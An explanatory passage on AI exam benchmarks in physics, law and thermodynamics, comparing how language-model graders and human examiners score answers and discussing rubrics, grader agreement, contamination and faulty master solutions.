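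| Extracted values with correct values | 98.0% | 1.25 | 4.75 |
| Whole answer with correct values | 96.7% | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| Whole answer with whole master solution | 89.7% | 20.5 | 11 |

The difference is larger than the percentages suggest. Judging by its score, Gemini got about 120 answers wrong. GPT-mini accepted about one in six of these when it compared whole texts, but only one in a hundred when it compared extracted values. Kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, is roughly 0.78 for whole texts and 0.96 for extracted values.

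Suppose a model solves the block problem correctly up to the last step, but then gives the puck a final speed of v₀M/m, as if it had received the block's momentum instead of its energy. The result is x = Lm/M. Most lines still match the master solution, and the explanation reads well. Gao and colleagues suggest that a grader comparing the full texts may give too much weight to the matching lines and fluent style. It may also mistake the correct result in the master solution for the model's own. If the final results are extracted first, the grader only has to compare Lm/M with the correct result, L√(m/M).

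The middle row of the table shows that much of the improvement comes from shortening the master solution. GPT-mini accepted 12 fewer wrong answers when it had only the correct values to compare with. Extraction stopped it from accepting another seven but also made it reject about three more correct answers, perhaps because it sometimes copied the wrong value.

As in Karlsruhe, some of the grading errors cancel out in the total. GPT-mini misjudged about 31 answers when it compared whole texts, but these errors would have raised Gemini's score by only about three points. Grading by extracted values lowers the score by about one point.

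The test covers one model's answers, one grader and no image problems. A stronger grader might be harder to mislead with a long text. High agreement also does not show that the master solutions are right, because if the experts relied on a wrong one, they and the grader would agree on the wrong mark.

### What happens to partial credit

As the falling-stone question showed, a grader who checks only final results can give Carla credit despite her invalid steps and give Ben none. Checking the speed as well as the energy would not help Ben, because his one mistake makes both wrong.

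A model can also get the block problem right without analysing the collisions. The answer has to be a distance, so it must be L times a function of m/M, and a square root is a reasonable guess. In another of the paper's examples, a charged and slightly conducting slab fills the gap between two metal plates joined by a wire, and the problem is to find the current through the wire. The solution takes eleven steps to show that the current from the leaking charge exactly cancels the current from the weakening electric field. The answer is therefore zero, and a model that guesses zero gets the same credit as one that derives it.

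An automatic grader can instead follow a rubric and give partial credit, as with a thermodynamics exam in Zurich, but then it again has to judge the steps. Gao and colleagues report a simpler measure, *variable accuracy*, which is the share of variables correct in each problem, averaged over all problems. Their main score, *question accuracy*, is the share of problems with every variable correct. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores 66.0% on variable accuracy and 59.7% on question accuracy.

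Gao and colleagues take this gap as a sign that many failed answers made partial progress, but the model got only about 16% of the variables right in an average failed problem (6.3 points spread over the 40.3% of problems it failed). Variable accuracy counts only finished results, so it can't show partial progress on a problem with one variable, like the block problem. Question accuracy, by contrast, is very strict on problems with many variables. A model that gets each of five variables right 90% of the time, independently of the others, solves the whole problem only 59% of the time.

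### Scores at release

The table shows question accuracy for some of the models.

| Model | All 449 problems | Text only | With image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.7% | 64.9% | 48.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.5% | 58.7% | 48.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.0% | 58.0% | 48.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.8% | 51.1% | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.7% | 52.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 47.4% | 48.5% | 45.1% |
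| Grok 4 | 41.7% | 47.5% | 29.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.5% | 19.7% | 9.7% |

Some of these models scored too close together to rank. Gemini 3 Flash solved two more problems than Gemini 3 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved one more than Qwen3.5, the best model with freely downloadable weights. Qwen3.5 did almost as well on the image problems as on the text problems, while Claude scored 16 points lower on the image problems and Grok 18 points lower.

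### Where the solutions went wrong

To find out why models fail, Gao and colleagues examined the 200 problems that Gemini 3 Flash had not solved. GPT-mini split each master solution into a chain of sub-questions with answers that a grader could check, and people reviewed the chains. Gemini then tried each sub-question eight times, with the earlier sub-questions and their answers in the prompt. It usually got 80% to 90% of the sub-questions right on the text problems.

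Gemini next tried to solve the whole problem when given sub-questions, with or without their answers. The sub-questions helped more with their answers, especially in the middle of the chain. A single sub-question with its answer helped nearly as much as a long series without answers. Accuracy stayed low with a single sub-question and no answer, so the improvement did not come just from trying again.

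Gao and colleagues conclude that the model fails mainly because it can't reliably produce correct intermediate results and carry them through a long derivation, rather than because single steps are difficult. But their figures also allow a simpler explanation, that errors on single steps add up. The master solutions to the failed text problems have about 11 steps on average. At 80% to 90% accuracy per step, Gemini would get one or two of those wrong even with every earlier result supplied, and one wrong step is enough to fail the problem.

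Solution length also seems to matter little. The failed text problems needed 10.9 steps on average, compared with about 10.6 for the solved ones, as inferred from the paper's overall average. If every step carried the same independent risk of error, the difference would be roughly two steps. Failure probably depends more on whether a problem contains a particularly hard step, which would also explain why one correct intermediate result helps so much.

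The model's solutions to the text problems were about 14% longer than the master solutions. Gao and colleagues think the extra steps are inefficient and add chances for error. But instructors often skip steps that seem obvious to them, so a longer solution is not necessarily worse.

An intermediate result can also help the model when its reasoning was not at fault. If a problem is ambiguous, a result from the master solution shows which reading the instructor had in mind. If the master solution is wrong, its intermediate results may lead the model to the same wrong answer, which the grader would mark correct. The analysis covers only problems that Gemini failed, and these are the most likely to have such faults.

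### Public problems, limited reasoning and faulty solutions

The problems came from public web pages, so models may have been trained on many of them. The Harvard sheet with the solution to the block problem, for example, is dated January 2003. Part of the 59.7% may therefore be recall, but contamination does not explain the failures, since it would normally raise a score. The risk of contamination is greater for later models because Gao and colleagues have also published their data.

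The limit on reasoning probably lowered the scores. Models of this kind reason at length before they write an answer, and Gao and colleagues stopped this reasoning after 16,000 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 12,000 English words. The limit is not unfair, since students have a time limit too, but Gao and colleagues do not report how often models reached it. The limit also affects the step analysis, because a model that is given an intermediate result needs less reasoning to finish.

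Errors in the master solutions could matter more. Repeated use in class does not remove them all, as readers showed when they corrected Landsburg's answer key. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checked six other physics benchmarks for such errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, answered the questions. In four of the benchmarks, physicists then examined only the questions on which the grader had rejected all of the model's attempts. Three of these four, like CFE-Bench, draw on existing exercises and exams.

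| Benchmark | Questions examined | Faulty question or solution | Grader's error | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |

The model was at fault in only four of the 152 cases. Most of the grader's errors came from PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which grade by fixed rules. In one case, a rope tension of P/(3√6) received no credit under these rules because the master solution had √6P/18, which is equal. CFE-Bench should avoid most such errors because a language model compares the values and is instructed to accept equivalent forms, although no method of comparing answers can correct for a wrong master solution.

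UGPhysics is the most similar of the three to CFE-Bench because it has undergraduate problems and uses a language model to help grade answers. Ansari and colleagues removed 18 of the 100 questions sampled from it because they were faulty. If 18% of CFE-Bench were also faulty, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had failed every faulty problem, it would have solved 268 of the remaining 368, or 73%. This is an upper estimate for that fault rate, and the experts who screened CFE-Bench may have left far fewer faulty problems.

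Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 90.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 92.1% on the corrected UGPhysics questions, with four attempts at each question. Before the corrections, Gemini scored 86.5%, still far above its 64.9% on the text problems of CFE-Bench. CFE-Bench may be harder, since its experts removed easy problems, but the limit on reasoning and any faulty solutions would also widen the gap.

The newest models scored in *Classroom Final Exam* are from February 2026, and much stronger ones have appeared since. As models improve, faulty problems cause a growing share of the remaining failures, so the problems a strong model gets "wrong" are a good place to start checking the master solutions.

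## Law exams: when experts disagree and several answers are defensible

Two students can argue for opposite outcomes in a law exam and both deserve a good grade, whereas valid methods in mathematics and physics normally lead to the same result. Graders of law exams therefore can't rely on checking final results. They have to judge the arguments, even when they have a master solution, and experienced examiners often judge the same argument differently.

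### LEXam: the lowest of three marks

*LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from 340 exams at the University of Zurich's law faculty. It has 2,841 open questions with professors' master solutions and 4,696 multiple-choice questions. The exams date from 2016 to 2023 and cover Swiss, European and international law, in German or English. The exams and solutions were on a public website, so models may have been trained on both.

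One question concerns a contract between A and B, who live in Switzerland, and C, who lives in France. The contract requires disputes to be resolved "either by arbitration in Switzerland or by French courts", and B wants to start arbitration against A. Students must decide whether the Swiss Private International Law Act determines the clause's validity. The Act requires, among other things, that at least one party live abroad. According to the master solution, Switzerland's highest court counts only the parties to the proceedings, here A and B, so the Act does not apply. But the professor noted that this view is disputed. A student who counts everyone who signed the contract, including C, would find the residence requirement met.

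Three language models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B, grade each open answer. They receive the question, the master solution and instructions that two legally trained members of the team refined in a pilot. Each gives a mark from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and only the lowest mark counts. This limits the effect of models grading their own answers too generously. Qwen3-32B, for example, gave its own answers an average of 57%, while the other two graders gave them about 45%.

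| Model | GPT-4o's marks | DeepSeek-V3's marks | Qwen3-32B's marks | Published score (lowest mark for each answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.1 | 76.5 | 77.6 | 70.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 74.0 | 75.7 | 67.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.0 | 67.8 | 71.3 | 62.8 |
| GPT-4o | 66.2 | 66.1 | 67.4 | 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.4 | 17.6 | 24.8 | 10.0 |

GPT-5 leads by almost three points, but only because the lowest of the three graders' marks counts. Their average mark is 77.4 for GPT-5 and 77.3 for Gemini. The rule lowers Gemini's score more because the graders disagreed more about its answers. With GPT-4o as the only grader, Gemini would have come first by four points.

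These models are from 2025 or earlier, and models from late 2026 are much stronger. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the newest models scored on the open questions, got only 55.4. One possible reason is that Fan and colleagues limited each model's reasoning and answer to a combined 8,192 tokens.

LEXam has no student baseline for the open questions because the university did not allow students' results to be used. When Fan and colleagues tried automatic grading on some human answers, the marks agreed less closely with experts' judgement than they did for models' answers. Law students write concisely under time pressure, and the team had developed the grading instructions on models' longer answers. A score of 70 therefore doesn't correspond to any grade in Zurich. On 30 multiple-choice questions with four options, a bachelor's student scored 60% and a lawyer with doctoral-level training scored 80%. GPT-5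 scored 63% on the full set of such questions, but two people and 30 questions are too few for a baseline.

The multiple-choice scores also depend on the number of options. Each option is a combination of legal statements, such as "only 1 and 4 are correct". On questions with five statements, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69% with four options but 36% with all 32 possible combinations. A model can often find the answer among four options by judging one or two statements, but with 32 it has to judge all five correctly. A model that gets each statement right about 81% of the time would be expected to score 36%. On questions with 16 options, the best newer models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both scored about 52%.

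### SteuerEx: points for each legal statement

*SteuerLLM* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteuerEx, a benchmark of 115 questions from 18 tax law exams at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg. It keeps the original exams' points, which total 1,035.5. The master solutions consist of separate legal statements, each worth between 0.5 and 13 points. An automatic grader compares the model's answer with one statement at a time and gives full, partial or no credit. The answer's score is the sum of these points.

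The best model, DeepSeek-R1, earned 39% of the points. SteuerLLM, which Wind and colleagues had trained on German tax law, earned 28%, and GPT-4o-mini earned 22%. SteuerLLM's training data was built from about 1,800 exam questions from the same university. The team removed duplicates of these questions, but close variants may have remained, so SteuerLLM might do worse on another university's exams.

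Students averaged between 54% and 63%, depending on the area of tax law. Wind and colleagues write that the average student beat every model in all six areas, but in their figures DeepSeek-R1 scored 62% in the fundamentals of tax law, where students averaged 57%. The comparison is approximate because the benchmark leaves out exams that rely on tables or graphics, and because the models had no access to the statutes, which students normally have during German law exams.

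Fifteen long cases among the 115 questions also account for almost half of the points, and DeepSeek-R1 scored between 20% and 40% on them, depending on the area. All the models tested date from early 2025 or before, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

### How much law examiners differ

In a study published in 1968 by Stephen Klein and Frederick Hart, 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The intraclass correlation was 0.58 for a single professor and 0.96 for the average of all 17, according to *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and models grade legal answers.

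The *Spearman–Brown formula* connects the two figures. If r is a single grader's ICC, graders account for 1 − r of the variation in marks. Averaging the marks of k graders leaves the real differences between answers unchanged but shrinks the graders' part to (1 − r)/k. The reliability of the average is therefore

R = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For 17 professors, this gives 17 × 0.58 / (1 + 16 × 0.58) = 9.86 / 10.28, or 0.96.

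| Graders | Reliability of their average mark |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.81 |
| 7 | 0.91 |
| 17 | 0.96 |

Three graders are thus enough to reach about 0.8. The formula assumes graders make independent errors. If they all reward the same irrelevant feature, averaging their grades does not remove the error, and the formula counts their shared preference as a real difference between answers. According to Nagl, grades for law essays rise with length, legible handwriting and legal jargon.

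The Spearman–Brown formula also helps compare automatic graders with people. In BenGER, a benchmark of German case solutions that Nagl helped to build, an automatic grader's marks had a correlation of 0.76 with the average of three human reviewers. Comparing this with a single reviewer's ICC of 0.63 would make the grader look better than it is, because averaging three reviewers' marks cancels out much of the noise and makes the average easier to agree with. The formula gives the average a reliability of 0.84, so a fourth human reviewer should correlate with it at √(0.63 × 0.84), or about 0.73. The automatic grader was therefore about as good as another person.

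A master solution does not remove the differences between graders. Clemens Hufeld (2024) had 15 or 16 people grade each of 15 scripts from a German mock exam for beginners. The graders had the master solution but no rubric. Nagl reports that the highest and lowest marks for the same script were on average 6.47 points apart, on a scale from 0 to 18 on which 4 is a pass. This range grows with the number of graders, so two graders would typically differ by less. If the marks follow a normal distribution, two randomly chosen graders would differ by about 2 points.

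In a later German study by Michael Strecker and colleagues (2026), graders agreed more closely when they had a rubric. On a public law mock exam, marks spread over 5.25 points among graders without a rubric and 2.94 among a separate group with one. Part of this 44% reduction could come from differences between the two groups. Closer agreement also doesn't guarantee that the marks are right, because if a rubric leaves out a valid argument, all the graders who follow it will wrongly deduct the same points.

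For LEXam, three experts with Swiss law degrees each spent about ten hours marking the same 50 model answers from 0 to 10. Their marks had an average correlation of 0.70 but a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.49, and two experts differed by an average of 1.95 points. Kappa is lower partly because it also counts differences in how strictly the experts marked.

Fan and colleagues then tested whether their automatic grading could replace an expert. They left out one expert at a time, averaged the other two experts' marks for each answer, and checked whether the left-out expert's mark or the automatic mark was closer to this average. The automatic mark was closer on 34 to 37 of the 50 answers, depending on which expert was left out. This result is probably somewhat too favourable, because they chose the combination of graders and the lowest-mark rule using the same 50 answers.

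The experts are also not hard to beat. Fan and colleagues tried a grader that gives every answer 3 out of 10 without reading it. It failed their statistical test but still won 51% of the comparisons. An automatic grader can therefore agree with experts more than they agree with each other and still make many mistakes.

Agreement was even lower in SteuerEx, where three people with a background in tax law graded 20 individual statements. Their ICC was 0.37, and all three gave the same mark to only three statements. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of their marks has a reliability of only 0.63. Exam totals should be more reliable, because errors on many statements partly cancel out. But the low agreement shows that splitting a master solution into small steps doesn't make each step easy to grade, because graders still have to decide how much credit a half-correct statement deserves.

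### When a sound answer skips a step

In 1991, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that examiners may not mark a defensible solution as wrong if the student argues for it consistently and with weighty reasons. The court based the ruling on the freedom to choose an occupation, because these exams control who may enter a profession. Nagl explains that a defensible solution can still earn fewer points if it is weakly argued. German courts also forbid examiners from counting a mistake twice when it leads to a follow-on error, but examiners decide how much weight to give the follow-on error.

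A master solution usually follows one line of reasoning and assigns points to its steps. Suppose Tom agrees to water Eva's valuable orchids, unpaid, while she travels. He forgets, and they die. Students must decide whether Eva has a contractual claim for damages. Step A, worth four points, is whether Tom made a legally binding promise or only offered a favour. Step B, worth six, covers his breach of duty, his fault and the damage. According to the master solution, the promise was binding because Tom knew what the orchids were worth.

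Mia agrees, argues step A perfectly and gets half the points for step B, which gives her 7 out of 10. Noah argues, just as well as Mia, that unpaid help between neighbours is a favour without legal consequences. If he is right, the contractual claim fails at step A and there is no reason to discuss step B, so he stops. His answer is defensible, but its mark depends on how the grader scores the missing step.

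| Treatment of step B | Noah's score |
|---|---|
| Zero points, because nothing is there | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Not applicable, so only step A counts | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| Question also asks what follows if the promise was binding | 4 points plus his points for step B |

Under the first treatment, Noah loses points for a lawful choice. Under the second, he scores higher than Mia although he has shown less. The third, which German exams sometimes use, lets the examiner see whether Noah understands step B, but the question has to ask for it in advance. Otherwise the examiner needs a separate rubric for Noah's path that awards points for the quality of his argument rather than the number of steps.

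A third student, Lea, also stops at step A, but because she wrongly believes that every contract must be in writing, so she loses points for step A. Step B is missing only because of this mistake, and the examiner must decide how many points to deduct for the omission. Noah and Lea reach the same conclusion and leave out the same step, so a grader who only checks which parts of the master solution are present cannot tell their answers apart.

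LEXam's grading instructions deal with only part of this problem. If the professor wrote "+/−" next to a point in the master solution, graders must accept sound arguments in either direction. Noah would then keep the points for step A. But graders must also score in proportion to the parts covered and assume that the master solution contains everything needed for a perfect answer, so Noah could still lose the points for step B.

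The automatic graders must also penalise deviations from the master solution "unless you are certain they are legally correct and relevant". The experts had the same instructions for reference, but under their own guidelines they were not to deduct points for additional content that is legally sound. So an automatic grader that is unsure about an unusual argument should deduct points, whereas an expert can work out whether the argument holds.

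Nagl found no study that had deliberately tested automatic graders on legal answers containing defensible alternatives or follow-on errors. BenGER provides some indirect evidence. Its automatic grader and human reviewers disagreed most about presentation and about results that a student had reached by a different path than the master solution.

### Missing a minority view and a fatal error

Examiners can also disagree about an answer that reaches the expected result. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and 26 language models graded 15 answers to questions in the style of the Thai bar exam. Every grader received the question, the official grading regulation, the master solution and the answer.

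The regulation sets a range of points for each combination of final answer and quality of reasoning. A correct final answer with good reasoning earns 7 or 8 points out of 10, and one with unusable reasoning earns at most 1. But it doesn't specify how to grade a correct final answer that leaves out the decisive provision. Three answers to a question about a company director's authority reached the correct result but cited only the general rule, not the exception for people who deal with the company in good faith, which decides the case. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 points, and the third gave them 1 or 2.

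Of the 26 models, 22 gave marks in or near the majority's range, and three gave marks between that range and the strict examiner's. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the strict examiner, but its average of 2.33 was still above that examiner's range of 1 to 2.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Over all 15 answers, alpha was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for three leading models. The whole difference comes from the question that the regulation leaves open. On the ten answers to the other two questions, alpha was 0.75 for both groups, so the overall figures don't show that the models grade more reliably.

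A student's mark here could change by about six points depending on the examiner, and the models' marks don't show this. Researchers who choose the automatic grader that agrees best with the examiners' average will tend to reject any grader that shares the minority view. Adding more models doesn't solve the problem if they all favour the same reading. However, the majority may well be right, and three answers and one strict examiner are a small basis for a general claim.

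In the same study, eight of the models also took the exam alongside 42 law students, and the examiners did not know that any of the candidates were models. The models averaged 13.1 out of 30 points, within the range of the students' scores but below the usual pass mark of 15.

A Polish study by Michał Karp and colleagues (2025) found a more serious grading error. They had language models write three judgments for the qualifying exam for the national board that hears public procurement appeals. The official committee failed all three for fundamental errors, with scores of 8 to 37 out of 100. An automatic grader that had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave them 85 to 90, as Nagl reports.

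Adding up points may partly explain such a gap. If a rubric divides 100 points equally among 20 criteria, a judgment that misreads the decisive provision but meets the other 19 criteria gets 95. A committee can fail the same judgment because it decides the case wrongly. Nagl recommends that examiners define in advance which errors should fail an answer, but nobody has tested whether this would have caught the errors in Poland. Three judgments are too few to estimate how often automatic graders miss a decisive error, but they show that it can happen even when the grader has the right criteria and the right solution.

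### Rubrics or comparisons in pairs

Rubrics usually bring automatic graders closer to human ones. Kevin Cope and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 grade 205 scripts from four US law school finals. Nagl reports that GPT-5's marks correlated with the professors' at 0.78 to 0.93 when it had their rubrics, and at 0.66 to 0.80 when it did not. In a German study, adding a rubric and a master solution raised the weighted kappa from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law, although the public law figures come from only 16 scripts. But the same additions made GPT-5.1 agree less with the human graders.

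A rubric also makes a mark easier to challenge. Students can see where they lost points and argue that the grader overlooked a step in their answer. If the rubric is wrong, the examiner can correct it and have every script marked again. Readers can also check a benchmark's published rubric, as Landsburg's readers checked his answer key.

Instead of scoring each answer separately, a grader can use *pairwise comparison* and decide which of two answers is better. One advantage is that a grader's strictness doesn't affect the result, since someone who gives every answer three points less than a colleague still prefers the same answer in any pair. The method may also suit questions with several defensible answers, because the grader can weigh one argument directly against another, but Nagl found no test of this.

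The best evidence for comparing legal answers in pairs comes from JudgmentBench (2026), in which practising lawyers judged answers to 30 legal tasks, both in pairs and against a rubric. The researchers had instructed a model to write the answers at three levels of quality, so they knew the intended order. The lawyers' comparisons had a rank correlation of 0.91 with this order, but their rubric marks had a correlation of only 0.15. When GPT-5.4 was the grader, the correlations were 0.38 for comparisons and 0.20 for rubric marks.

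Nagl raises two objections to this result. First, the better answers in JudgmentBench were better in every respect, whereas one real answer may be stronger than another on the first legal issue and weaker on the second. A grader then needs to know how much each issue counts, which a rubric specifies. Second, nobody had checked the JudgmentBench rubrics against graded answers, so their poor performance may reflect flaws in these particular rubrics more than in rubrics generally. On the US finals, comparing scripts in pairs using the rubric worked no better than using it to mark each script separately.

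The larger problem is that comparisons alone cannot produce a pass mark. A common way to turn them into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score s and sets the probability that answer A beats answer B at

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. If we add five points to every answer's score, all the probabilities stay the same, so the comparisons fit a class of excellent answers just as well as a class of failures. This doesn't matter for ranking models, but researchers need a fixed standard to claim that a model passed a law exam.

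Graders who compare answers in pairs could set a pass mark by including answers that an examiner has already graded. If a model's answer regularly beats one that barely passed, it has probably passed too. Students and readers would still want to know why one answer beat the other, so the grader would have to give a reason for each criterion. Nagl notes that nobody has yet tested this combination on legal answers.

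## One thermodynamics exam in Zurich, graded by people and by three generations of AI

Here, students wrote the answers and language models only graded them. This is relevant to exam benchmarks because they increasingly rely on automatic graders, often checked against people on a small sample, such as the 50 answers that experts marked for LEXam. At ETH Zurich, teaching assistants marked every solution step in the thermodynamics exams of 252 students. *What a difference two years make* (Kortemeyer, 2026) compares their marks with those of three AI grading systems, each built with the best OpenAI models available to the researchers at the time. Kortemeyer also led the two earlier studies in this comparison and had tested ChatGPT on an introductory physics course in 2023.

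### The exam and one of its solutions

The exam took place on 30 January 2024. Engineering students had two hours for four problems, with 18 parts in total, about a reactor, an aircraft engine, a gas under a piston and a freeze-dryer. Of the 434 students, 252 agreed to take part in the research, and their handwritten answers filled 3,041 pages. Two teaching assistants graded each problem, and a third regraded the exam of any student whose average was low enough to mean repeating the semester. The pass mark was 26 points. *Grading Assistance for a Handwritten Thermodynamics Exam using Artificial Intelligence* (Kortemeyer, Nöhl and Onishchuk, 2024) gives the maximum as 65, although the points listed for the parts add up to 69.5.

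Part 1(b) shows how the rubric works. Cooling water enters the jacket around a reactor at 288.15 K and leaves it at 298.15 K. Students must find its thermodynamic mean temperature, which is the heat the water absorbs divided by the increase in its entropy. In the master solution, h is the enthalpy and s the entropy per kilogram, and c is the heat capacity:

T = (h_out − h_in) / (s_out − s_in) = c(T_out − T_in) / (c ln(T_out / T_in)) = 10 K / ln(298.15 / 288.15) = 293.12 K

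| Step | Points |
|---|---|
| Mean temperature as heat absorbed divided by change in entropy | 1 |
| "Ideal fluid" model for the changes in enthalpy and entropy | 1 |
| Result, 293.12 K | 0.5 |

A student who averages the two temperatures gets 293.15 K. A grader who checks only the final result might take the difference from the correct value for a rounding error and give full marks, but under this rubric two of the 2.5 points depend on the derivation.

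### Three ways to grade the same pages

In the 2024 study, the program Mathpix converted the handwriting into text, and GPT-4V described the diagrams in words. GPT-4-32k then compared the text with the master solution and marked each part ten times, and the researchers averaged the marks. They had also tried the assistants' finer rubric on Problem 1, but GPT-4 often skipped some of the 22 items or gave more points than an item was worth. When they asked for a single mark for the whole problem, GPT-4 added 2.5, 2.5, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 and got 11.5 instead of 11.

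*Assessing Confidence in AI-Assisted Grading of Physics Exams through Psychometrics* (Kortemeyer and Nöhl, 2024) describes the next system, which Kortemeyer's comparison dates to 2025, when the study appeared in a journal. GPT-4o transcribed the pages, and GPT-4-Turbo graded one part at a time using the rubric items but no separate master solution. For each item, it estimated how fully the student had met the criterion, again in ten runs. An average of 60% on a two-point item earned 1.2 points. The assistants almost always gave either full credit or none for an item, so a mark of 1.2 would differ from theirs.

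In 2026, GPT-6 Astra received an untranscribed scan of each student's whole exam, together with a 25-page document containing the questions, master solutions and rubric. The model decided yes or no on each of 95 criteria, and an ordinary program checked that no decision was missing and added up the points. GPT-6 Astra had generated the list of criteria itself, including accepted alternatives and rules for follow-on errors. It graded each exam only once.

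Such rules matter even for a small calculation. In part 1(c), one student used a heat flow of 65 kW and a temperature of 295 K, where the master solution has 62.18 kW and 293.12 K. The student got 0.0462 kW/K instead of 0.0455, and the assistants gave full marks. The 2025 rubric listed only 0.0455 and reduced credit for numerical errors, so a grader who followed it literally would have deducted points.

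### Slope, offset and the pass mark

To compare the totals, Kortemeyer fits a straight line:

AI mark = offset + slope × human mark

The *offset* is the AI mark on the line for a student who got zero points from the assistants. The *slope* is the number of points the AI mark rises along the line for each additional human point. With perfect agreement, the offset is 0 and the slope is 1. *R-squared* (R²) is the share of the variation in AI marks that the line accounts for, and here it equals the square of Pearson's r. Like r, it doesn't detect consistently harsh or lenient grading, so a grader who always gives half the human mark still gets an R² of 1.

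The last two columns of the table apply each line to a student at the pass mark and to a strong student.

| Study | Offset | Slope | R² | AI mark for 26 human points | AI mark for 50 human points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | −0.42 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 17.9 | 34.8 |
| 2025, final rubric | 1.44 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 13.9 | 25.4 |
| 2026 | 1.85 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 27.8 | 51.7 |

The 2025 system would typically have failed even a student with 50 points. The 2024 system was also too strict, even with its pass mark lowered to 24. About 95% of the students it passed had really passed, but it passed only half of those who had.

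The 2026 system is slightly lenient. A student who just passes with 26 points from the assistants gets 27.8 from the AI on average. If the pass mark stays at 26, students to whom the assistants gave between about 24.2 and 26 points would typically pass instead of failing, because the AI would raise their scores to at least 26.

Individual marks also scatter around the line. If the AI totals had a standard deviation of 12 points, a figure chosen for illustration, an R² of 0.94 would mean that they scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 12 × √(1 − 0.94), or about 3 points. If that scatter is normally distributed, a student with exactly 26 human points would still fail by the AI's marks more than a quarter of the time, and a student with 23 would pass about a third of the time.

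Subtracting 1.8 points from every AI mark would remove the leniency but not the scatter. When the slope isn't 1, we can subtract the offset and then divide by the slope, but with the 2025 slope of 0.48 this would double the scatter. Mok, Akhtar and colleagues tried this correction on another set of physics answers in *Using AI Large Language Models for Grading in Education* (2024) and found that some marks ended up above 100% or below zero. The correction also requires human marks for at least some of the answers to estimate the offset and slope.

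In a benchmark, a slope of 0.48 would make the gap between two models look half as large as it is.

### The diagram question

Kortemeyer also compared three parts in detail, using the same students in all three years.

| Part | R², 2024 | R², 2025 | R², 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1(b), derivation, 2.5 points | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| 2(a), diagram, 8 points | 0.003 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| 3(a), numerical calculation, 5.5 points | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.74 |

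In part 2(a), students had to sketch how the temperature and entropy of the air change as it passes through an aircraft engine. Points depended on which states were connected and on the direction and shape of the lines. In 2024, the AI marks for these sketches were almost unrelated to the assistants' marks. The grader saw only a description of each sketch, so even grading it ten times could not recover a line that the description left out. Some descriptions were useless. One from GPT-4V gave distance as a possible meaning of the "S" on the horizontal axis, which stands for entropy. It also misread the "T" for temperature on the other axis as an "I", possibly for intensity.

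The model, the rubric and the form of the input all changed at the same time, so their effects on the improvement to 0.80 can't be separated. Much of the improvement may come from giving the model the sketch itself. Some may also come from correcting copying errors in the 2025 rubric, such as those in part 1(b). Giving GPT-6 Astra the old transcriptions with the new rubric, and then the scans with the old rubric, would help to separate the causes.

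Models' answers on benchmarks are usually typed, so if most of the gain came from better reading of handwriting and sketches, most of it would not carry over to grading them.

Even in 2026, agreement between the AI and the assistants varied across parts of the exam. The line for part 3(a) has an offset of 1.11 and a slope of 0.77, so the AI typically gave 1.1 points to an answer that the assistants gave 0, and 5.4 to one that they gave the full 5.5. Its leniency on this part mainly helped weak answers.

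Mistakes by the assistants may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Kortemeyer did not have people regrade the exams independently, so we don't know whether another assistant would have come closer to the recorded marks than GPT-6 Astra did. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (Cvengros and Kortemeyer, 2025) describes a case from a later exam at ETH in which the AI was apparently right. A student had written Ti, the symbol for titanium, and an assistant had probably read it as the correct answer, Tl, for thallium.

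### What a rubric adds

Mok and colleagues, at University College London, changed only the information given to the grader. They took 30 undergraduate problems in mechanics, electromagnetism and quantum mechanics and had GPT-4 write three solutions to each. Four graduate students marked all 90 solutions. Four models then each marked them twice, once without help and once with a mark scheme that gave a master solution and the points for its steps.

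Without the scheme, GPT-4's marks followed a line with a slope of 0.56 and an offset of 42 percentage points. With it, the slope was 0.92 and the offset 7 points. The table shows the mark each line predicts for a poor solution that people gave 40%.

| Grader | Mark without scheme | Mark with scheme |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77% | 72% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% | 73% |

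All four models gave poor solutions too many points, and only GPT-4 with the scheme came close to the human marks. The scheme raised GPT-4's correlation with those marks only from 0.75 to 0.80, so it mainly corrected how many points GPT-4 gave rather than how it ranked the solutions.

GPT-4 was also grading its own solutions, and without the marking scheme it overrated them most when they contained the most mistakes. Mok and colleagues suggest that a model is bad at grading problems it cannot solve, but they acknowledge that a grader who is generous to everyone would produce the same pattern.

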